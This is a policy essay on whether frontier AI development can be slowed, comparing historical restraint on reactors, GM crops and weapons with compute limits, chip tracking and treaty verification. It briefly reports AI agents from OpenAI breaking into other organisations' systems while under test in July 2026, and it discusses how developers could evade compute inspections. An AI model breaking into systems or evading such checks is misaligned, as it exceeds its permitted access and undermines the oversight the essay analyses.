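So far no broad measure shows that deliberate restraint has slowed AI. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model of that name a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. This is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year Epoch reports as the trend since September 2024.

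The pauses could hardly have shown up in the index anyway. OpenAI's two general halts to training lasted 25 days in total. Even if the whole field had lost all of that time, the index would be only about one point lower (14 × 25 ÷ 365), too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between models. Astra was also well advanced before the first halt, so any effect would be more likely to appear in later models. METR's alternative measure, the length of task that a model can complete, has become unreliable for the best systems because its tests are too short.

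Construction figures don't show a slowdown either. The National, citing the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the capacity of American data centres under construction rose 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026. Those figures predate the pause in Texas and the November elections. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so if the governors keep their promises, computing power would probably not be affected before 2028.

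## How the technologies were slowed, and whether the same means fit AI

The governors paused data centres by withholding the permission that big projects need, as officials had earlier done with reactors and GM crops. People slowed the historical technologies in seven main ways, often using several at once, and each depended on conditions that AI may or may not meet.

| Means | Cases | Conditions it needed | Fit with AI |
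|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that raise cost | American reactors | A regulator over every project; weak demand | Poor while spending grows this fast |
| Refused or delayed permits | GM crops in Europe; vaccine challenge trials | Projects that officials can find and must approve | Good for data centres; improvised for models |
| Categorical bans | Germ weapons; blinding lasers; heritable gene editing | A workable definition; little loss for those who accept it | Poor, for want of a definition |
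| Norms among scientists | Recombinant DNA; geoengineering experiments | A small field with little money at stake | Poor, though few people have the skills |
| Public opposition and refusal by buyers | German reactors; GM food | Local decisions; good substitutes | Good against sites, poor against products |
| Withdrawal of public funds | The American supersonic airliner | No private investors willing to take over | Very poor |
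| Warning shots | Chernobyl; Fukushima | An accident that people hear about; organised opponents | Partial, since companies can keep incidents quiet |

### Costs and permits

Expensive rules helped to end American reactor orders, but demand for electricity was also growing more slowly at the time. Demand for AI is rising fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If safety rules made all computing 20 per cent more expensive, that budget would still buy 2.5 times as much as the year before, instead of 3 times as much. Regulators would have to triple the cost of computing to stop the growth. Reactors did become several times more expensive, but partly because new rules made builders redo work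 on half-finished plants. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that forced companies to retrain finished models.

Refusing permission works no matter how much money the developer has, and the American government tried it in June 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that an executive order Trump signed that month, meant to set up voluntary testing, created a *de facto* licensing regime. The administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

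According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), the order on Fable came only days after the launch. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that rival models could do the same thing and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. So a government can stop a release within days, but this one had no neutral procedure for deciding whether it should. The nuclear regulator had published standards and public hearings, which made its delays much harder to dismiss as arbitrary. The order also applied to a finished model, so it came late if the danger lies in building one.

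Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, asks how far the lessons from the AI Impacts cases on reactors, geoengineering and vaccine trials apply to AI. He is struck that regulators could block things worth billions of dollars, which he attributes partly to the lopsided blame they face. He sees no reason for blame to work differently with AI, but is unsure whether an AI regulator would have the same incentives. He suggests considering something like the boards that review medical research. Such a board could judge each system separately, so the law would not have to define a dangerous system exactly, although the members would still need to know what to look for. At present, the company that profits from a model usually decides whether it is safe enough.

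### Seeing who is doing what

Officials can refuse permission only to people they can find. PJ Media's *U.S. Businesses Begin to Confront the Four Realities of AI* quotes Andrea Morris of Forbes, who argues against a global pause for this reason. She says a moratorium can work if regulators can identify the people taking the risk, locate them and make them stop, but that AI is too widely distributed for this and nobody can govern it like human cloning or nuclear arms.

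Her condition explains why the germ weapons ban failed in the Soviet Union, where outsiders had no right to inspect. It explains human cloning less well. Cloning a person would take only a small laboratory, which is much easier to hide than a data centre, yet nobody is known to have done it. Technical difficulty helped prevent it, but so did scientists' unwillingness to try. Nobody was policing the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 either. Monitoring matters most when some people are determined to go ahead, as several AI companies plainly are.

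Morris's description of AI as distributed fits the use of finished models better than the training of frontier ones, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022 to Google alone. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so a government could restrict both by regulating the companies they rent from. However, the data do not cover every owner, and inspectors would most want to find the owners who avoid being counted.

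Chip-making is also concentrated in a few companies, which would help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start straight away by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities against the designs their owners have declared. Similar checks on a data centre could rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

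It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Korzekwa points out that anyone who starts building a reactor in the United States soon becomes conspicuous, but a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading AI companies, so AI training could be hidden among plenty of ordinary work.

Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check. Inspectors could re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. A simpler method is to restrict how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a slow one to everything else. The group can still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but it cannot exchange data with other groups quickly enough to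 join a large training run. Even so, they consider such verification difficult, and most of the methods they discuss need years of research first.

A frontier data centre is about as easy to find as a reactor, but an inspector inside it will learn less than one inside a reactor. A developer who wanted to cheat could also spread the training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that if training worked well across thousands of consumer devices, checks that focus on AI chips would fail. Whistleblowers might still expose a project spread over small clusters.

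### Defining what to forbid

Negotiators were able to ban blinding lasers because they found a definition that excluded useful lasers. Some legislators hope to do the same for AI by banning only superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a British bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, and similar legislation that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced in the United States. Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI has drafted its own bill, says such a ban would let other AI development continue. But an AI developer may not know how capable a system will be until after training it, whereas a laser's designer knows what the laser is for.

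Governments have mostly used the amount of computing as a simple proxy for the harm an AI model might do. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, required developers to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no agreement among researchers on whether such thresholds are a good idea. The American speed limit on supersonic flight is a similar proxy, but aircraft always make shock waves at Mach 1, whereas the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling.

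*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to train an AI system of a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even the low figure would quickly undermine a fixed limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that forbids training with more than 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. If the computing needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today could be trained below the monitoring threshold in a little over four years. At a factor of 60, it would take just over one year.

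The draft treaty also forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations at half their peak speed. That margin is sensible now, but if efficiency kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway.

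Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules based on compute and finds that all count training, but none imposes duties based on inference, the computing a model does when it is used. It cites four ways to build a frontier system and stay under a threshold: train a smaller model further (fine-tuning), reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let a model compute for longer before it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

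Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so they set their limit low. It would forbid new training runs as large as the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and has been freely available since January 2025. This limit leaves more room for error than a ban on superintelligence alone, but it lacks the narrowness that made the laser ban acceptable to armies.

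Limiting chips alone would not be enough, because researchers could keep finding better algorithms. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, a gain that would normally take roughly two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit some research, though they call such bans "normally a bad idea".

### Norms among researchers

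A ban on research would be far easier to enforce if most researchers agreed with it. Korzekwa expects social norms to be the main thing that carries over from his cases to AI. He thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations as at least as villainous as building a reactor or infecting volunteers without permission. But he doubts that AI researchers could make a topic taboo as climate scientists did with geoengineering, because AI is no longer a young field and many people have invested their careers in it.

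A recent case from biology suggests that a moratorium may need very favourable conditions to hold. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all natural ones. Immune systems and antibiotics might not work against mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been working on mirror cells herself under a large American government grant. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* says the moratorium has held so far and attributes this to five conditions.

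AI clearly fails two of Mint's five conditions. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of mirror biology, and no government had staked its competitive position on it. AI researchers also disagree about whether the harm would be uncontainable, whereas the biologists agreed that it would be, and most of AI's pioneers have not abandoned their own work. AI comes a little closer to meeting the last condition, a community small enough to coordinate, because Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. That is few enough to interview, but far more than the roughly 150 scientists who settled the recombinant DNA rules at Asilomar. Mint's claim that all five conditions were necessary is too strong to rest on one case, and the moratorium has not had a hard test, because nobody could yet make what it covered.

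AI company staff have begun to speak up together. Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 signatures on the summer's open letter about pacing AI development, at least a quarter of them anonymous. Some of the anonymous signers presumably feared for their careers. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, signed by name and immediately postponed some of their own experiments.

### Buyers, funders and accidents

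European supermarkets and their customers lost little when GM ingredients disappeared, but people who gave up AI would lose something they use. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and Korzekwa expects companies to capture AI's value more easily than anyone could capture the benefits of nuclear power or geoengineering. Public opposition is more likely to succeed against data centres, because the neighbours put up with the noise and the strain on the grid, while most of the customers live elsewhere and can't vote in the town.

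Private investors would not pay for the American supersonic airliner, so Congress could end it by refusing to fund it. AI companies raise their own money. Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, so withdrawing government research grants would make little difference to the largest companies.

Accidents might change this, and some campaigners already treat the events of 2026 as warning shots. Miotti cites the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who said that people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti's group wanted a ban before the break-in, so the accident strengthened an existing demand, as accidents did with reactors.

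But an accident can change policy only if people hear about it. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, whereas the Soviet Union concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for more than a decade. A break-in by an AI agent is more like the Sverdlovsk outbreak, because often only the developer knows whose agent it was. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds gaps in the European duty to report such incidents and suggests that American state laws may be ill-equipped for them too. It cites two other cases, one in May and one in June 2026, that became known only later.

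Korzekwa raises a more basic worry about learning from accidents. Most past risks grew with the amount of technology in use, so someone who fears nuclear waste will think two plants are about twice as bad as one and will see some value in halving the number. If a single AI system could endanger the world, restraining AI as strongly as nuclear power was restrained would still be inadequate, because France, South Korea and others kept building nuclear plants.

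### Whether stopping deployment would stop development

In Korzekwa's cases, limits on using a technology also held back its development. When American utilities stopped ordering reactors, the industry lost practice. Rules and public opposition discouraged small experiments with new designs. Reactors remained expensive and unfamiliar, which gave utilities less reason to order them.

Deploying a model gives AI companies experience and money that help them develop the next one. In 2023 OpenAI said it had to "continuously learn and adapt by deploying less powerful versions of the technology" (quoted in Reason, 2023). Epoch AI says growing revenue and funding have allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown.

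But a company can train a model without customers and use it internally. Scher and colleagues mention that some large technology companies say AI already writes a substantial fraction of their code. A developer banned from selling its best system could still use it to write software and run experiments for the next one. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026 were being tested at the time, so a ban on releases would not have stopped them.

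A ban on deployment might speed up research at first. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for research and training. If it had to close its services, it could use all of its compute for research and training, for as long as it could pay the rent. Without sales it would depend on investors, who might not wait long. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips and have other profitable businesses, so they could keep going for longer. A short ban would therefore do little to slow development, while a long one might slow it a great deal and leave only the richest companies in the field.

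Korzekwa says he is very uncertain about all this. He notes that the line between testing and deployment is unclear, and that the income and experience developers gain from systems everyone agrees are safe might be enough for them to build dangerous ones.

### Preventing invention and preventing copying

If limits on use are unreliable, it matters more when restraint is applied. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the group's case studies, argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of a technology that already exists. Invention needs capital, skilled people, the prospect of profit and usually one or two cities where these come together. If regulation crushes such a cluster, he says, the work typically does not just move abroad. A country that copies a finished technology can do without most of these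 conditions, because the designs exist and the benefits are obvious.

His best evidence again comes from nuclear technology. The American rules applied only in the United States, yet countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. By his count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons but only the United States and France developed them independently, although he is unsure about Israel. GM crops support his argument less well. BASF moved its plant research from Germany to North Carolina, in a country that was already a leader in the field, and farmers outside Europe kept planting more GM crops. A similar move is a real possibility for AI, since both the United States and China have strong developers.

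Heninger accepts that AI differs from earlier technologies because researchers can work remotely and anyone can send a finished system abroad as software. But he argues that governments can apply the law where the researchers live, and that most proposed rules concern hardware, which is expensive and easy to track. He also expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talent would go elsewhere. This is a fair reason not to assume that past yearly efficiency gains would continue, since they come from a period of rapidly growing investment. But it applies only once a pause is established, and the pause would have to last through its first few years, when researchers would still be eager to work.

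Some opponents think only a worldwide police state could sustain an indefinite ban on AI. Matthew Barnett, one of them, has argued that gradually tightening rules might sustain a pause for 50 years but not for 1,000. Most of the global pauses Heninger knows of have lasted about 50 years, so history offers little evidence about longer ones. Heninger doubts that a police state would last any longer, because each generation has to be persuaded to maintain the institutions it inherits.

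*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, draws a different conclusion from the fact that AI is easy to copy. Because knowledge spreads and nobody can verify how capable a frontier system is, it recommends controlling the most dangerous uses instead of trying to stop AI. It favors restraints that benefit each party whatever the others do, beginning with human control over lethal uses. Controlling use suits models that people can already copy, but it offers no protection against a system that is dangerous as soon as someone builds it. Limits on use are also hard to agree on, as the long negotiations over autonomous weapons show.

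## How much the cases prove

The historical cases could be evidence for three claims of very different strength: that societies can hold back a valuable technology, that they often do, and that they could probably do it with AI. Grace was answering people who thought slowing AI was futile, so she needed to show little more than that restraint is possible, but anyone who plans to slow AI needs to know whether it is likely.

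One good case is enough to show that restraint is possible, and Germany is such a case. Its government closed working nuclear reactors at a cost of billions of euros a year, and most Germans approved.

To show that restraint is common, someone would have to count every occasion when people could have gained a lot from a technology that others objected to, including the occasions when they went ahead. Nobody has made that count. AI Impacts looks only for cases where people held back, so its method cannot produce a frequency. It has about fifteen cases, including those it has not investigated, which would be half of all such occasions if there have been 30 in history but 1.5 per cent if there have been 1,000.

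### What the lists leave out

People who collect examples of technologies that societies resisted have no reason to record those that societies used despite warnings, such as leaded petrol. Several American workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would harm everyone else. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, but a government committee found no grounds for a ban and sales resumed the next year. Leaded petrol was still on sale in 2021 in Algeria, the last country to give it up.

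The list of cases is most nearly complete for nuclear weapons, because historians have tried to identify every country that took an interest in them. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts about 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and South Africa built some but later dismantled them. So between a quarter and a third of the programmes produced a bomb, a surprisingly low share for such a powerful weapon. But some of the countries that stopped, such as South Korea, had American protection, and others gave up under foreign pressure. The total also includes countries that only considered a programme.

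Maas thinks people undercount cases of restraint because abandoned projects leave few traces. He is probably right that many abandoned projects are missing from the record, but people abandon them for many reasons. One of his examples is an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect radio communications. The United States launched hundreds of millions of them in 1963, then lost interest as communications satellites improved, though astronomers had also protested. Another is DARPA's programme to develop thinking machines. The American military research agency dropped it in the early 1990s because it favoured more practical computing, not because it feared AI. A search for forgotten projects might therefore find many more abandoned technologies but few that people gave up out of concern.

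Maas claimed in his essay that electric cars, which had about the same share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, declined because they seemed less masculine. One reader found this deeply implausible and blamed the batteries. Another replied that culture and engineering were too closely connected to separate. This reader argued that electric cars seemed feminine partly because they suited short trips and did not need cranking by hand, and that a better image might have attracted the investment to improve them.

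The battery explanation is much stronger. Petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours per kilogram, and a lead-acid battery of the time held perhaps 25. Even with an engine that wasted 85 per cent of the energy, a kilogram of petrol did the work of about 70 kilograms of battery. More investment would not have closed that gap quickly. In any case, the electric car is not an example of restraint, because nobody gave it up for fear of the harm it might do.

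### Scoring the cases

The table shows how the main cases fare on five tests. The third column shows whether the people who held back could have kept the benefits for themselves, and the fourth shows whether concern about harm, rather than cost or technical difficulty, stopped the technology.

| Case | Ready to use? | Could they have gained? | Did concern stop it? | Did rivals hold back too? | How long? |
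|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Since 1978, weakening |
| German reactors | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Since 2011 |
| Recombinant DNA experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seven months |
| Human cloning | No | Hardly | Partly | Yes | Since 1997 |
| Heritable gene editing | Barely | Hardly | Partly | Yes, after one breach | Since 2015 |
| American germ weapons | Yes | Hardly | Partly | No | Since 1969 |
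| Blinding lasers | Yes | A little | Yes | Yes, as far as is known | Since 1995 |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Since 1998, weakening |
| American supersonic airliner | No | Hardly | Partly | No | Since 1971, weakening |
| Solar geoengineering | No | Partly | Yes, for experiments | Yes, so far | Since 1974, weakening |
| Covid challenge trials | No | Doubtful | Partly | Yes | About a year |

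If ten years is long enough, only blinding lasers pass all five tests, and they pass the test on gains only because armies would have had some use for them. If the Pentagon gave up nothing by cancelling its laser, no case passes all five. Recombinant DNA fails only on duration. German reactors and European GM crops were worth far more than blinding lasers, but other countries went on using both.

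In none of these cases did every rival give up something of great value to itself for at least ten years, which is what a lasting worldwide halt to frontier AI would require. This doesn't prove that such a halt is impossible, since there are only eleven cases and they weren't chosen at random. But people who say history shows that AI can be stopped are going beyond the evidence.

### How long restraint lasted

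Nine of the eleven restraints are still in force in some form, so it is too early to say how long restraint usually lasts. The other two lasted seven months and about a year, and averaging only those would give an estimate that is far too low.

Restraint has mostly weakened where a technology became more valuable or less harmful. Owners of data centres now want steady power from reactors, engineers have learned to make sonic booms quieter, and European breeders can edit crops precisely. Germ weapons and blinding lasers have not become much more attractive to governments, and the bans on both have lasted, although the Soviet Union broke the germ weapons ban almost at once. AI becomes more valuable every year, so a pause would probably come under increasing pressure unless evidence of danger grew as fast.

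Maas writes that Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years, the longest government ban in his essay. Historians dispute that description, since the government kept its own guns and licensed gunmakers. Japan also faced no serious foreign enemy for most of that time. It began buying modern weapons soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

### How far a case should change an estimate

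Cost alone could have produced some of these outcomes, even if no one had been concerned about the technology. Bayes' rule can show how much this weakens a case as evidence. It multiplies the odds someone gave a claim beforehand by a likelihood ratio to get the updated odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

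To use illustrative numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 3) that public concern is powerful enough to stop very valuable technologies. They then learn that a country stopped using such a technology. Suppose also that, if concern is that powerful, the chance of this happening was 80 per cent.

Now suppose that the technology was cheap and working well, like Germany's reactors, so that without powerful concern the chance of stopping was only 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8, the odds become 8 to 3, and the estimate rises from 25 to 73 per cent. Suppose instead that demand was falling and costs were rising, as with American reactors, so that without powerful concern the chance of stopping was still 60 per cent. The ratio is then 80 ÷ 60, about 1.33, and the estimate rises only to 31 per cent.

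Ten cases with a ratio of 1.33 would raise the estimate to 86 per cent if they were independent and nobody had selected them, but neither is true here. Several of the cases have common causes, such as the growth of the environmental movement around 1970. And if researchers search hundreds of technologies for examples of restraint, they will probably find ten even if concern has little power, so finding them is weak evidence. A few cases where cost clearly wasn't the reason are stronger evidence than a long list of weak ones.

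### Who could have kept the benefits

AI Impacts' main doubt about its cases is that the people who could decide to use a technology may not have stood to gain from it. Its partial answer is that governments pay for benefits that nobody can sell, for example by subsidising solar panels and obesity research, which suggests that they want such benefits. A government that closes reactors and accepts more deaths from air pollution is therefore giving up something it values. This strengthens the German case but does little for cases where a company made the decision.

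AI is different because its developers can charge for it. In 2023 AI Impacts pointed out that the value at stake in its cases was large compared with annual funding for AI, which it put at around $100 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capital spending is now close to $1 trillion a year, so that comparison is much less reassuring.

### Local restraint and single failures

Hardly anyone doubts that one country could slow its own AI industry, but it is less clear that this would slow AI worldwide. One reader of Maas's essay made this point and noted that many of his examples involve only one or two countries. The same is true of German reactors and European GM crops, the most valuable technologies in the table that were clearly stopped because of concerns about them.

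AI Impacts suggests that scientists may have more influence across borders than governments do, because they belong to international communities. Climate scientists' distaste for geoengineering discouraged experiments in many countries without any treaty. This argument is reasonable for a young field that depends on grants, but less convincing for AI, where researchers disagree about the danger and companies will hire those willing to go ahead.

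The germ weapons ban kept some value even though the Soviet Union and Iraq violated it. But if a single AI system could endanger the world, as Korzekwa fears, restraint on AI would have to hold everywhere. Suppose ten developers could each build such a system but have agreed not to, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of breaking the agreement. The chance that all ten comply for ten years is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. With only two developers, it would be 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent.

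These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that one developer's decision doesn't affect another's. But they suggest that restraint on AI would be much safer while few organisations can build the most capable systems. Even restraint that eventually failed could help, if people used the time to make such systems safer.

### The argument that technology is predetermined

In October 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of a start-up called Mechanize that wants to automate the whole economy, published a much more sweeping objection. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of technology, at least roughly. They think people can delay an invention but will end up with much the same technologies in much the same order. This is close to Bostrom's completion conjecture, except that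 he does not say in what order technologies will arrive.

Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the process that the aluminium industry still uses. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice for an almost identical design. Civilisations that had no contact also developed many of the same things. The Aztecs and the Spanish, for example, both had irrigation, currency, monumental buildings and professional armies.

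This is good evidence that one inventor's scruples will rarely stop a technology that many others are working on. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments or large parts of the public can stop one, because hardly anyone was trying to stop the telephone or a cheaper way to make aluminium.

Barnett and colleagues discuss some technologies that people tried to restrict. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and the American government gave up restricting strong encryption in the 1990s. These examples belong in any count of temptations that people did not resist. But Barnett and colleagues chose them because the restrictions failed, just as Grace chose hers because restraint seemed to work. Books, machine designs and software are also easy to copy or smuggle, so they resemble a finished AI model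 more than the data centre needed to train one.

Some skeptics dismiss nuclear power as a test because coal and gas are adequate substitutes. They think the true test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit their spread. They are right that nobody prevented the invention. But most of the countries that considered building a bomb did not build one, so the result of this test is mixed. They accept human cloning as a counterexample, but think it proves little because clones would take decades to give anyone an advantage and cloning has been feasible for only about a generation.

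Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the determinist position cannot be proved wrong. Determinists can say that any technology people develop offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology they don't develop either offered none or hasn't had enough time. He also gives examples of societies that didn't use technologies they could have made. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and after the Romans nobody made concrete as durable as theirs for nearly two thousand years.

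His objection counts against determinism as a law of history, but it does less to show that AI could be stopped. Determinists could make their claim testable by saying in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage, and most people would put AI near the top of that list.

Drago wants to steer technology more than stop it. He points out that governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before they could compete with fossil fuels, and he wants people to develop AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. The energy example shows that people can speed up the arrival of a better technology, but it is weaker evidence that the new technology will displace the old one, since the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024. Both sides also have commercial interests. Drago co-founded a company that makes AI to work on behalf of individual users, and the Mechanize essay ends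 by inviting readers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. According to Fortune, the company's three founders came from Epoch AI, which Besiroglu helped start in 2022.

The strongest part of the determinist case is that AI could be useful in almost every kind of work. Europe could do without GM maize because ordinary maize is nearly as good, whereas a country that refused AI altogether might fall behind in everything. But few people who want to slow AI propose giving it up. If a government banned only systems more capable than today's, companies could go on selling today's models, which would serve as the substitute. How well this worked would depend on how much better the banned systems were. If they could do most jobs and the permitted ones couldn't, the temptation to break the ban would be enormous.

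Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay may be possible, and delay is most of what Grace was proposing. In her 2022 post, Grace suspected that people tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, and so dismiss a stall that cannot last forever. A determinist can believe that superintelligence is certain to arrive and still accept that a policy could postpone it by twenty years. Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and great wealth. Their reason bears on whether slowing AI is desirable, not on whether it is feasible.

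Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that arguments from past cases leave out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. A civilisation able to form and carry out intentions as a whole could choose its technologies. He admits that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so. If he is right, past cases understate what people could do in future. The recent record is mixed, however, since several European countries are leaving the landmine treaty and the talks on autonomous weapons have produced little.

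Believing that a technology is inevitable may also help to make it so. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), written nine months before the Mechanize essay, considers the related question of whether AI that matches people across many tasks will transform society. It argues that the disagreement depends less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about how technology develops, and that forecasters often assume the pattern they claim to find. For example, Theodore Modis, a critic of predictions of endless exponential growth, assumed in 2005 that internet use would follow an S-shaped curve and level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

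Fisher and Severini conclude that if such AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Companies would also want to build profitable AI even if they thought progress could stop. Changing one company's beliefs might not achieve much, because that company would still have to worry about rivals that hadn't changed theirs.

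## Whether competition makes restraint on AI infeasible

In most of the historical cases, people who held back had little to fear from those who carried on. European governments lost no power by refusing GM crops, Concorde embarrassed the United States without threatening it, and nuclear weapons protected Americans from Soviet biological weapons. Many people think AI is different because if one company slows down, a rival will take its customers and researchers and build the same system anyway, perhaps less carefully. They also expect China to catch up if the American government slows all its companies. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might draw level about six months into an American pause.

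The prize may also be larger than in any earlier case. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the claim that the first country to build AI better than people at nearly all mental work would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way against every other country indefinitely. They doubt this is possible, because the country would have to be able to survive nuclear retaliation. But if a government feared that a rival could gain such an advantage, it would have a strong reason not to come second, and might even attack to stop the rival from coming first.

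Competition between American companies is easier to address than competition between the United States and China, because one government can make the same rule for all the companies, while no government can do that for both countries.

### Three games

Grace argues that people are too quick to call this situation an arms race, and she uses three simple games to explain why. In each game, two players decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1. If only one player builds, that player also takes 10 from the other. If both build, neither takes anything. In the second and third games, building can also destroy everything, in which case each player loses 10. The chance of this is *p*, whether one player builds or both do.

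A player who builds alone gives up 1, then either loses 10 in a disaster, with probability *p*, or gains 10. The average result is −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*. The other player loses 10 either way, in the disaster or to the builder.

| Outcome for a player | Any *p* | Arms race (*p* = 0) | Safety-or-suicide race (*p* = 0.5) | Suicide race (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
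| Both build | −1 − 10*p* | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Builds alone | 9 − 20*p* | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Passes while the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If the rival passes, building is better than passing when 9 − 20*p* > 0, which means *p* is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10*p* > −10, which means *p* is below 0.9. So if *p* is below 0.45, each player should build regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, each should do whatever the other does. If *p* is above 0.9, neither should build, even if the other does.

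In the middle range, two cautious players can both hold back without a treaty, but each has to trust the other. At *p* = 0.5, a player should build if it thinks the chance that its rival is building is more than one in five. At *p* = 0.8, that threshold rises to seven in eight.

With these payoffs, the 5 to 10 per cent chance of extinction given by the median AI researcher in Grace's surveys falls well within the range where the game is an arms race. But Grace made up the payoffs, and she says the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If that loss is set at 100 instead of 10, being the only one to build is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 8 per cent (9 ÷ 110). A player who accepts the researchers' estimate might therefore reasonably decide not to start.

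Making the disaster worse does not change the threshold for following a rival, which stays at 0.9, because in these games the rival's project has already created all the danger and a second project adds none. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose one project creates a 20 per cent chance of a disaster with a loss of 100. The average loss from staying out is then 28 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10). The average loss from joining in is 1 plus 100 times the new chance of disaster. If a second project makes everyone hurry and pushes that chance above 27 per cent, staying out and losing the race is better.

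### When the players disagree about the danger

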